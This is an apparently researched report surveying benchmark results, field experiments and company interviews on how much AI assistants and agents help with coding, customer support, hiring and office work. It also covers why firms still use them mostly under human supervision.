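Most tests report how often a model succeeds on average, but a firm that wants to stop checking a model's work needs to know how often it fails on tasks it can normally do. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong in trials, and arranged the final 544 in groups of four close variants.

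The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% on a stricter score, which requires a model to answer four variants of a question correctly on four tries each, for 16 right answers in all. Single-try scores can also understate differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

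About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. An office could learn not to give an agent the first kind, but the second kind requires someone to check everything. This problem grows with agents because small error rates add up over many steps.

People working alone answered the original question from each group correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the top models did on a single try. Kelly and colleagues had already dropped questions that fewer than three of four people could answer, so the true human rate on such questions is probably lower. They didn't ask anyone to answer 16 times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. The questions are closer to puzzles than to office tasks, and they involve no tools or follow-up.

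### Coding and other work on like terms

Coding and office tests usually have different tasks and graders, so their scores aren't comparable. A few tests cover both kinds of work, or something close to them.

GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers fields where the firm expects customers to pay most for the best models, including software engineering, finance, law and chip design (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). When the test launched in early November, the best model scored 12%. By the end of the month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the newly released GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on the 206 tasks but found it bad at software engineering.

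*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review report on the tasks requiring judgment that METR added alongside the coding tasks.

| Test | Coding or the nearest equivalent | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2026 | Models usually match or beat the skilled people tested | Staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful; models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments |
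| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Better results on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis | Worse results on open-ended tasks, such as designing a graphic from examples |
| *Humanity's First Exam*, top nine models | 83% to 98% on the strict score for math and rule-following | 62% to 90% on the strict score for reading images |
| GDPx, November 2026 | The leading model is weak at software engineering | The same model leads across all 11 fields |

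Models do better at coding in METR's and Epoch's tests, but their results depend mainly on whether a task is clear or open-ended. They also do well at data analysis in Epoch's tests, and much of that is office work. Reconciling two thousand invoices against purchase orders is a clearer task than deciding what a software product should do. On this evidence, agents should be nearly as good at routine accounting as at routine programming, if they can read the documents. Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Google's test, which matters to a department that receives scanned delivery notes.

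GDPx is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. It covers one model's results in mostly technical fields and, by design, excludes large parts of the economy, including insurance and real estate.

Testers have also examined computing jobs much more thoroughly than other jobs. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 public tests of agents to the occupations in O\*NET and counts an occupation as covered if the tests contain at least five questions on one of its tasks. By that standard, the tests cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, 33 of 48 in business and finance, 21 of 51 in office and administrative work, and 6 of 22 in sales. Mercor sells data to AI developers, so it profits if they think there are too few tests, but this ranking of fields is plausible.

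A sales manager who wants to know whether agents can handle customer accounts therefore has little evidence to use. AI companies also have fewer ways to find out where their models fail at sales, which could keep the models weaker in that area.

### What the tests leave out

A test has to be self-contained so that different agents can take it on the same terms. Florian Brand and Greg Burnham reviewed tests of economically valuable work in February 2026. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, agents will become more useful as they improve on these tests, but the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

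Much of what an office worker knows is not in any file. A clerk may remember that a certain supplier always corrects its invoices after a phone call, or that the warehouse often logs deliveries a day late. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when they had more context, but an agent connected to a firm's database may still lack what the staff have never written down.

Real requests are also vaguer than test questions, and people sometimes ask for the wrong thing. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on tax work with incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one task, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether she should sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that the break would expire around the end of August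 2027, because she must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. A good adviser would have told her about the deadline even though she hadn't asked. Surge AI sells training data and gains from showing such weaknesses, but it is easy to see that a client would resent this omission.

In the simulated companies, the colleagues are scripts or other models. ORGWorld's colleagues follow scripts that its designers wrote. Unlike real colleagues, they don't hold a grudge over last month's mistake or stop replying because they dislike the new system. Errors also have no consequences outside the test. If an agent offends a supplier, its score drops, but nobody has to find a new supplier. People may need to supervise an agent more closely than its score suggests when one failure would do much more harm than one success would do good.

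Some features of the tests make agents look worse than they would be in a firm. Many tests give an agent one attempt and don't let it ask questions, while in a firm a clerk can correct it halfway. A firm can also write instructions for its own invoices, which a general test can't. Testers often pick tasks because models fail at them, as Google and SemiAnalysis did in different ways, so a low score may reflect how they chose the tasks more than how well agents do ordinary work. In July 2026, The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026) reported scores below 25% in a University of California, Berkeley, test of job tasks from more than 50 industries. Stronger models have since come out, and the scores don't measure how much of those jobs AI could help with.

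### How much of the gap is a shortfall in ability

As of early December 2026, firms don't let agents run office jobs unsupervised, probably mostly because the agents aren't capable enough. In July, the best agent did acceptable work on about one freelance project in six, and in November no agent met Epoch's standard for employees. Even an agent that matched the best result from a simulated company would give a manager three bad days in ten.

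Lack of ability explains much less of why supervised agents do so little in finance, sales or customer service. Programmers use agents that aren't always right. They kept using Claude Code although only about a third of their coding sessions ended in a verified success. If agents are nearly as good at clearly defined office tasks as at coding, as Epoch's results for data analysis suggest, the difference in ability is too small to explain such a large difference in use.

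Mollick (2026) goes further in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Having tried Fable 5.2 before its public launch, he considers it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with gaps that are no longer simple errors. But his definition leaves out dealing with other people, which takes up much of the day in sales and management.

Whether firms are right to keep agents away from whole office jobs also depends on the date. Anthropic drew its tool-call sample in late 2025 and early 2026, when the best agents could finish between 2.5% and about 4% of the freelance projects, and firms that held back then were mostly right. The models that completed more than half of the simulated workdays came out in the fall of 2026, and few firms can have rebuilt a department around them yet. A manufacturer that tried an invoice agent in January and gave up on it may have judged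 that agent correctly, but it would need to repeat the trial to know whether current agents do better.

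## What experiments inside firms have measured

Programmers keep using agents that often fail, so a firm deciding whether to buy one needs to know whether its staff get more done with it. Test scores aren't enough to tell, because a clerk whose agent settles half of all billing disputes may finish the week's work early or may spend the saved time checking the agent's work.

Comparing clerks who use an agent with clerks who don't can mislead, because the keenest clerks tend to try new tools first and may already have been faster. Randomly assigning the tool removes this problem by making the two groups alike on average in everything else. When random assignment isn't possible, researchers often use a staggered rollout, in which teams or firms get the tool on different dates and those still waiting serve as the comparison.

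An experiment can measure the effect of having access to a tool or the effect of using it. Suppose the manufacturer gives an agent to 20 of its 40 clerks at random, only five of them use it, and each of the five saves four hours a week. The effect of access is an average of one hour a week per clerk with access, while the effect of use is four hours. Researchers can calculate the effect of use by dividing the effect of access by the share of clerks with access who used the agent, as long as access alone has no effect.

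Most experiments so far have tested assistants, which suggest text or code to a person who decides what to do with it. Far fewer have tested agents that take over a task.

### Programmers with and without AI

Early trials with programmers found large gains. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which programmers with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type, finished a task 56% faster. It also cites later field experiments in which developers with AI produced 26% more on average, and newer staff gained most. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at Google in which 96 engineers worked on a complex task. It found that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

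A trial at METR in early 2025 found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who did 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

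Those models are long out of date, and the 16 developers knew their code unusually well, so they were not typical programmers. The trial's more lasting result is that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The second estimate was off by nearly 40 percentage points, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how many hours AI saves them.

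METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. In both groups, the margin of error ran from a sizeable speedup to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four. The total saving is 38%, but if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. METR had also cut the pay from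 $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some participants, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took.

The true saving was therefore probably larger than 4% or 18%, but nobody knows by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. People claim far larger speedups. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, though respondents estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

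### More code, and a queue to check it

Studies of coding agents mostly use records from many firms rather than assigning the agent at random. They usually count pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to check before the changes become part of the shared code. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of Cursor users in 2025. Companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default, according to Schulz in *The productivity impact of coding agents*. Cursor, which sells the agent, published that paper, and the number of merged pull requests can also rise because people split their work into smaller pieces.

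Sarkar's data also suggest that using an agent takes skill. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that more experienced developers were more likely to have the agent plan before it wrote code, and that people who planned first accepted more of its work. About 76% of the agent's users were software engineers, and the rest included designers.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed code further, to the point where firms put it to use. The August version of their paper covers 718 firms, with data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted late or not at all. They argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long security reviews, legal approval and pilots took, and so had little to do with how fast a firm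 was growing. If firms instead bought agents when they were preparing for a busy year, the estimated effects would be too large.

Chen and Stratton found that coding assistants had small effects, mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Yet the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. The number of people the firms employed did not change significantly either.

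Chen and Stratton updated their paper in mid-November with data up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes the new results from 655 firms. In the updated data, agents raised the number of lines of code by 44% and finished work by 13.7%, though Chen and Stratton call the second result borderline. The main obstacle was code review. The time between submitting a change and getting it approved grew by 56.1%, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each change. Firms responded by putting 22.7% less labor into writing code and 43.4% more into reviewing it.

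The extra checking seems to have worked, since the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Review is hard to speed up by hiring, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Chen and Stratton's model projects that software output would rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, but by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. These projections depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but the gap between them gives some idea of how much of the potential gain depends on faster review.

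*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports that gains similarly shrank between writing code and releasing it among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study compared developers who adopted each generation of tools with similar developers who had not. Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once interactive agents were added, and by 180% with autonomous agents as well. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. Quartz (2026) notes that the study covers public code, not companies' internal software, and that some of the new code may not have reached users yet.

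The 180% figure is much higher than the 20% rise in commits that Chen and Stratton found in August, partly because Chen and Stratton measured whole firms. If a fifth of a firm's engineers double their output and the others' output stays the same, the firm's output rises by 20%.

### Assistants in customer support and office work

Outside software, researchers have studied customer support most closely, because companies log every conversation. The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, covered 5,172 support workers at one firm. The firm introduced an AI assistant team by team, according to AI Native Landscape. The assistant suggested replies during customer conversations and raised productivity by 14% to 15% on average, and by 34% among novices.

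A larger trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found smaller effects (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). In early 2024, Alibaba randomly chose half of 5,940 support workers, all with less than a year on the job, to have access to an AI assistant for four weeks. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. Workers with access identified the problem 7.9% sooner, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and just as many customers came back within three days with the same problem.

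One reason for the small effects is that workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that the effects of actual use were about four times as large. But the workers with the best ratings before the trial got lower ratings when they used the assistant, and more of their customers came back. They also spent longer away from each chat while they handled other chats, so the tool may have disrupted routines that already worked well.

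Microsoft ran the broadest office trial, which gave access to its 365 Copilot assistant to about half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses records from Microsoft's own programs to measure how they spent their time between September 2023 and October 2024. People with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, and those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer. They also seemed to finish documents somewhat faster. They spent as much time in meetings as before, although they used Copilot most in meetings.

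Dillon and colleagues' explanation is that people could change some habits alone but not others. An employee can read email summaries without asking anyone, but can't shorten a meeting that six others attend. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, so few teams could have changed how they worked together. The share of weeks in which people used Copilot also ranged from 6% at one firm to 75% at another. A person's firm predicted their use better than their industry or earlier work habits did.

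A 2026 update of the study gives a similar figure. According to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, the saving on email across everyone with access was about 1.4 hours a week, or 12%, in the second half of the trial. The researchers found no clear change in how many tasks people did. The records don't include what people worked on, so they can't show whether people used the saved time for something more valuable.

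Evidence from accounting looks more favorable but is weaker. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Early evidence on human + Ai in accounting* (2025) describes data from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who adopted AI gave 55% more client support each week and moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to more valuable work. But the company that sells the software supplied the data, and accountants were not randomly assigned to use it, so those who adopted it may already have had more clients.

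In a product development experiment at Procter & Gamble, 791 employees were randomly assigned to work on real product ideas with or without AI, alone or in pairs. According to *The Cybernetic Teammate*, one person with AI did as well as a team of two without it.

### Agents that take over a task outside coding

In August 2024 Alibaba also tested an agent that talked to customers itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 302 support workers who supervised the agent with 345 who handled every chat themselves. The agent took only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of the trial's 680,676 chats. A worker watched each of these chats and could take over, and a monitoring program alerted the worker when the agent could not handle the problem or the customer sounded annoyed.

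Chats about standard problems became 16.8% shorter, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. But they rated the service 0.41 points lower out of five. The agent finished about a third of its chats alone, and the rest ended with a person taking over:

| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Length, compared with a human worker | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
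| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower |
| Problem was too hard for the agent | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change |
| Worker chose to step in | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower |
| Program detected annoyance | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower |

Customers disliked the agent even when it solved their problem. In the chats it finished alone, they were no more likely to return than customers of human workers, so Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked how it talked. Workers also made less effort once a customer was annoyed, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions, perhaps because they thought the chat could not be saved.

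The workers improved on the chats that the agent was not involved in. These chats became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, because workers switched between customers less often. Standard problems were a small part of the work, so these chats probably account for more than half of the total time saved.

An agent that conducts job interviews has done better. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) describes a trial with 70,000 job applicants, in which an AI voice agent interviewed some and human recruiters interviewed others. The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). Human recruiters judged all the interviews and decided whom to hire.

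Applicants whom the agent interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, a relative increase that would raise an offer rate of 10% to 11.2%. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, reports that 18% more applicants started work and 18% more stayed at least a month. Those hired were no less productive than others. Jabarian and Henkel think the agent drew out more useful information because it asked questions more consistently than many different recruiters did.

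The main comparison covers 53,660 applicants and excludes a third group, who could choose between the agent and a human. Some applicants refused to talk to the agent or ran into technical faults. The results may not carry over to senior jobs, where a firm interviews only a handful of people and applicants have more choice of employer. Still, the sample is large, and the study measured an outcome that firms care about.

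*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of randomized trials with millions of users at an international online retail platform. Adding generative AI raised sales in most parts of the business, by as much as 16.3% in one, but had no detectable effect in another. The gains were smaller where the platform's existing practices were already good.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to produce advertisements. The teams with AI made 50% more ads per worker and wrote better text. The experiment ran on a research platform, not inside a firm, so participants had no brand to protect or manager to persuade.

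Comparable trials of agents in finance or legal departments are hard to find, though some related work is under way. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, by researchers at Harvard Business School, is registered as a test of different ways of building agents at a large enterprise, including custom agents that draw on local knowledge. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* is registered as a randomized trial of AI tools for sales and support staff at a large technology firm.

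### Comparing the gains

Agents appear to help programmers far more than other workers when a firm counts lines of code, but the difference shrinks when the firm measures something closer to what it sells.

| Work | Effect at the step where AI helps | Effect further along |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents, 655 firms | 44% more lines of code | 13.7% more finished work (borderline) |
| Coding tools, GitHub developers | 180% more commits | 30% more releases |
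| Support assistant at Alibaba | Problem identified 7.9% sooner | Chats 1.1% shorter, no fewer repeat contacts |
| Support agent at Alibaba | Chats on standard problems 16.8% shorter | No fewer repeat contacts, lower ratings |
| Office assistant, 66 firms | 12% less time on email | No clear change in the number of tasks |
| Interview agent | 12% more job offers | 18% more people starting work |

Firms finished 13.7% more software after adopting agents, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that support workers solved about 14% more problems an hour with an assistant. The two figures aren't equivalent, because the first measures a whole firm's output and the second measures hourly output among workers who had the tool. The support study also used a much older model. But nothing in the table suggests that AI helps programmers ten times as much as it helps other staff. Agents are used more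 than ten times as much in coding as in most other business functions, at least by Anthropic's count of tool calls, so smaller gains elsewhere can't explain the difference alone.

Use doesn't seem to follow measured gains very closely. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Professional recruiters made the opposite mistake when they forecast the results of the interview trial, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Managers usually decide without a trial, so impressions like these probably influence what firms buy. If programmers tend to overrate AI and people in other departments tend to underrate it, coding would lead in AI use even where the gains were equal. But two cases are too few to establish that, and by late 2025 the developers who refused to work without AI may well have been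 right.

The trials outside coding also took place where AI was likely to do well. Alibaba gave its agent only the standard problems, and interviews for the same entry-level job are very repetitive. Companies that expect a poor result may never run a trial, or may not let anyone publish the results. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI brings useful gains in some office tasks, but it isn't enough to estimate how much an average finance or legal department would gain.

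### From one task to a whole firm

Alibaba's trial of its support agent lasted 17 days, and the company gave the agent to all its workers the next day. That left no comparison group, so the trial can't show how customers or workers would have responded after a year. Most of the other experiments also last only a few weeks or months. They add a tool to an existing job and rarely show what happens when a firm redesigns the job around it. An accounts department that let an agent match every invoice on arrival might need different staff, different rules for approving payments and perhaps different agreements with suppliers, but a trial that gives the agent to 20 of 40 clerks leaves all of these unchanged.

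The experiments also predate current models. The trials at Alibaba and Microsoft ended in 2024, well before the arrival of agents that now complete most of a simulated workday, while the latest data on coding agents run to August 2026. Current agents would probably solve more of Alibaba's standard problems without help. It is harder to predict whether customers would like them better, since the low ratings seem to have had little to do with whether the agent solved the problem.

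Few experiments measure revenue or profit. In Kenya, researchers gave randomly chosen small business owners an AI adviser that ran on GPT-4. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no clear effect on their average revenue or profit. Business advice covers many open-ended problems, and an owner still has to find the money and time to act on it, so this result is weak evidence about an agent that does a defined job.

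*Mapping AI into Production* reports on a trial that comes closer to testing reorganization. Among 515 fast-growing start-ups, researchers showed a randomly chosen group how other firms had rebuilt their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, mainly in product development and strategy. All the start-ups had technical training and credits for using AI models, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, so the difference came from knowing where to look for uses. Start-ups have few established processes to protect, so a manufacturer with forty accounts clerks would probably find it harder to act on the same examples.

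## What companies report about agents at work

Most evidence on what happens when a firm rebuilds its work around agents comes from what companies tell researchers, journalists and the public. Companies are more willing to talk about agents that work than about agents that failed, and some sell agents themselves. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of what agents can do in an office than of how many offices use them.

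### Agents in 26 fields

People who build agents describe a much wider range of work than the AI companies' records suggest. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, researchers from several universities, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 builders of agents between April and November 2025. The 69 deployed agents they sorted by field covered 26 fields. Technology and finance were the most common, followed closely by corporate services at 42%. An agent could count toward several fields. "Deployed" included pilots, so firms may since have abandoned some of these agents.

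Most of the agents do limited jobs for people who can check the result. About 93% serve people rather than other software, with 52% serving the company's own employees and 40% its customers. About 68% take at most ten steps before a person steps in, and 74% depend mainly on people to judge whether the output is good. One agent prepares the paperwork that clinicians need for an insurer's approval, another helps salespeople with customer care, and another helps engineers sort through software failures. Teams said they often started with their own staff because mistakes do less harm there and someone is at hand to catch them.

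These findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's tool-call records, where software makes up nearly half of agent activity and finance no more than a few percent. Much of the difference arises because the researchers' survey counted agents, not tool calls. It counted each deployed agent once, though 43% served hundreds of users a day and 26% served between tens of thousands and more than a million. Claude Code would also count as one agent. If a bank has nine small finance agents and one coding agent that makes twenty times as many tool calls as each of them, finance accounts for 90% of the bank's agents but only 31% of its calls.

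The researchers looked for respondents who build agents, through a summit, a meetup, an online course and social media. A firm that wants a coding agent can buy a finished one, while a firm that wants an agent to check loan files may have to build it. Programmers who use a finished product had no reason to answer, so the survey probably understates coding. It may also overstate finance. Four of the researchers work at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the researchers acknowledge that respondents probably lean toward their own professional networks. The paper presents its results as qualitative evidence, not as estimates of how common each kind of agent is.

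The survey is still good evidence that some agents outside coding have got past the demonstration stage, though only 86 of the 306 respondents described a system that had clearly reached a pilot or production. Builders named reliability as their biggest difficulty. Three quarters of the teams used no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions of the agent in use.

Better models don't automatically improve these agents. Teams write their instructions and checks to suit one model, and these can fail with a newer one, so one interviewed team kept old models running alongside the new. A working office agent can therefore be a generation or two behind the best models.

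### Bounded agents inside software development

Software companies lead in agent use, but many have handed agents less work than the usage figures might suggest. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 people at 12 companies about AI in software development. They placed each company on a six-level scale based on the most advanced practice in its everyday work.

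Seven companies used AI as an assistant that helps people write, debug and explain code. Four had agents with a defined job, such as reviewing changes or analyzing error logs. One had several agents that passed tasks to each other under human direction. None had agents that build whole programs from a general description. Two participants said that for complex or unusual tasks, writing the code from scratch was faster than checking the AI's code.

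At four of the companies, staff had built or tested more advanced agents that they had not made part of everyday work. Participants described four barriers:

| Barrier | What goes wrong | What some companies tried |
|---|---|---|
| Managing context | The facts an agent needs are scattered across code, documents and regulations, and there may be more of them than it can take in at once | Search tools that link the sources, though staff had to set the limits of each search in advance |
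| In-house content | Models perform poorly on a company's own programming languages, hardware and definitions | A searchable store of internal documents, which takes constant work to keep current |
| Unpredictable output | Results vary, and automatic tests can't confirm that a result is what the company wanted | Automatic checks followed by human review |
| Confidentiality | Some data must not leave the company's premises | Smaller models on the company's own computers, which are less capable |

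The barriers make each other worse. A company that keeps its data on its own computers usually has to use a weaker model, and if the model can't read some of the documents, a reviewer has to know what it missed. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues attribute most of the trouble to agents lacking information that the staff have and companies lacking an automatic way to check whether an agent's work is acceptable.

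At one company in a safety-regulated industry, experimental agents worked through possible malfunctions, rated how severe each would be and drew up a table of safety requirements. A person made the final evaluation. The company could not use the system for safety work because such work requires documented limits on how a tool behaves, and the agents' behavior varied too much to document.

Another company, which has its own programming languages and hardware, uses several agents to review code. The time to resolve a bug has reportedly fallen from days or weeks to hours. The company limited the agents to this narrow task, where a reviewer can check each result.

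The 12 companies are not a representative sample of industry. The researchers recruited through professional networks, which favored people who already knew about AI, and seven of the companies had more than 1,000 employees. Companies in the Software Center group paid for part of the research. These biases should make the companies look more advanced than average, so it is more striking that most of them were still using assistants. The interviews covered only software development, so they can't show whether finance or legal departments face the same barriers, though that seems likely. The manufacturer's invoice agent would also have to find a price agreement in somebody's mailbox, interpret in-house product codes and handle bank details that the firm may not want to send to an outside company.

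### What 58 Anthropic customers said

The broadest set of interviews is in *Working with AI* (2026), published by Anthropic, which sells agents. It covers 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. The companies range from AI start-ups to century-old manufacturers, and include law firms, hedge funds, publishers and trucking companies. Anthropic sorted the uses they described by who or what benefited. The largest group, 55%, raised the company's output, and the next largest, 19%, cut its costs. Only 7% benefited employees directly.

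Higher output doesn't always bring in more money, which may help explain why so few managers see AI's effect on profit. Suppose the manufacturer's clerks used to write off any billing dispute under $200 because it wasn't worth the time. With an agent, they pursue those disputes too. The department costs as much as before, so the firm gains only the money it recovers. Extra output brings in much more when customers pay for it, as with additional orders or faster delivery.

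According to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an account of the study on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, two thirds of the interviewees' companies were hiring less because of AI. Nine had cut back on outside contractors for work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Only two had eliminated jobs through automation and laid people off. One start-up said it would need four times as many employees without AI.

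Management's figures miss some of the gains from AI. One executive found that employees would not reveal how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Only 1% of the uses reported to Anthropic gave employees more rest, though employees may not have reported all such uses. If people hide the time they save, managers will underestimate what AI does in office jobs and may see less reason to pay for agents there.

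AI use that helps one person can also hurt another. Interviewees used the term "Claude grenade" for long AI-written text that a heavy user sends to colleagues. In one case, an IT department received seven pages of AI-written instructions. The sender may have spent seconds on a message that takes its readers many minutes to decipher, and a record of the sender's session would look successful. At another company, the chief investment officer discovered that an AI-written financial forecast was based on outdated assumptions.

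Anthropic says the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs around AI. Law firms, for example, can have AI draft some documents that junior lawyers used to learn by writing. Firms now have junior and senior lawyers review the AI's drafts together, so that the juniors still develop judgment.

Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that all the companies were Anthropic's enterprise customers, and that the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy. The sample favors success because a company that had dropped Claude could not have taken part. Interviewees were anonymous, which probably made them more candid, but they were still answering their supplier's questions. The uses also included ordinary chat, so the percentages don't describe agents alone.

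### Programs by people who don't program

Some office staff in Anthropic's interviews had started building their own software. A former airport operations manager made a program that tracks vehicles. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, made one that monitors filtration rates and learned from Claude that the language they were using was called Python.

These examples fit Anthropic's finding that people in other occupations succeed with Claude Code nearly as often as software workers do. The vehicle tracker was made for airport work, but some usage records would count it as software because it is code.

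Getting a program to work once is easier than keeping it running. The operations director of a large law firm planned to have AI build a recruitment dashboard but dropped the idea after working out what it would cost. Problems with such tools can appear long after the agent has finished building them. If a manufacturer changes its purchasing database, a reconciliation script that one of its accountants made may stop working, or keep running but give wrong totals, and the IT department may not know the script exists. Firms with many homemade tools need somebody responsible for them, and usage records don't show whether anybody is.

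### Three companies that changed course or started small

Freeport-McMoRan, an international mining company, provides one of the clearest examples of agents doing finance work at scale. Its sales invoices are hard to prepare because the price depends on the by-products in each load of material. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, reports that agents processed about $500 million of these invoices in six months. Bert Odinet, the company's chief information officer, says the savings have been significant but gives no amount.

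The $500 million is the value of the goods, not of the work that the agents saved. If it came from 5,000 invoices of $100,000 each, and the agents saved an hour of labor worth $50 on each, the company would save $250,000, or 0.05% of the amount billed. If the agents also caught pricing errors worth 0.1% of that amount, it would gain another $500,000. Accuracy could easily matter more than time in such a process, and a mistake by an agent could cost more than the hour it saved.

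Freeport-McMoRan chose invoices for its agents because the work was frequent, laborious and dependent on data. It is introducing agents in about ten areas, each with its own performance targets. After six months the invoice agents still covered only one product line, though the company plans to extend them to others.

Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, started with hundreds of agents for its own operations. "We chased too much all at once," said Andy White, the senior vice president in charge of Salesforce's use of its own products. The company cut back to a few agents that it strongly believed would bring specific benefits. White doesn't know how many of its processes now involve agents, but says every department has some.

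Kim Basile, chief information officer of the technology services company Kyndryl, had a similar experience. Kyndryl counted its agents in the first year, but Basile decided that the count was of little use in judging whether they were useful. The company now looks at whole business processes instead. A survey that asked Salesforce or Kyndryl how many agents it has would poorly measure how much it depends on them. Salesforce's move to fewer agents would look like a retreat from AI, even if the few that remain do more work than the hundreds did.

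Adobe used agents to redesign an internal help desk that serves more than 30,000 employees. Toni Vanwinkle, who co-chairs the company's work on AI, says companies should ask what the saved time led to, such as faster sales, and not just how much was saved. The number of requests a help desk closes can be misleading. In Alibaba's trial, the agent shortened chats but lowered customers' ratings. Adobe's employees are also more forgiving than paying customers, who can go elsewhere.

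Speed also limits the use of agents that talk to the public. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background, and some handled requests in hourly or nightly batches. The other five needed immediate answers, and for the voice agents among them, the delay before each reply was the main difficulty. Accounts work may be easier than customer service to give to a slow but careful agent, because an invoice can wait until morning.

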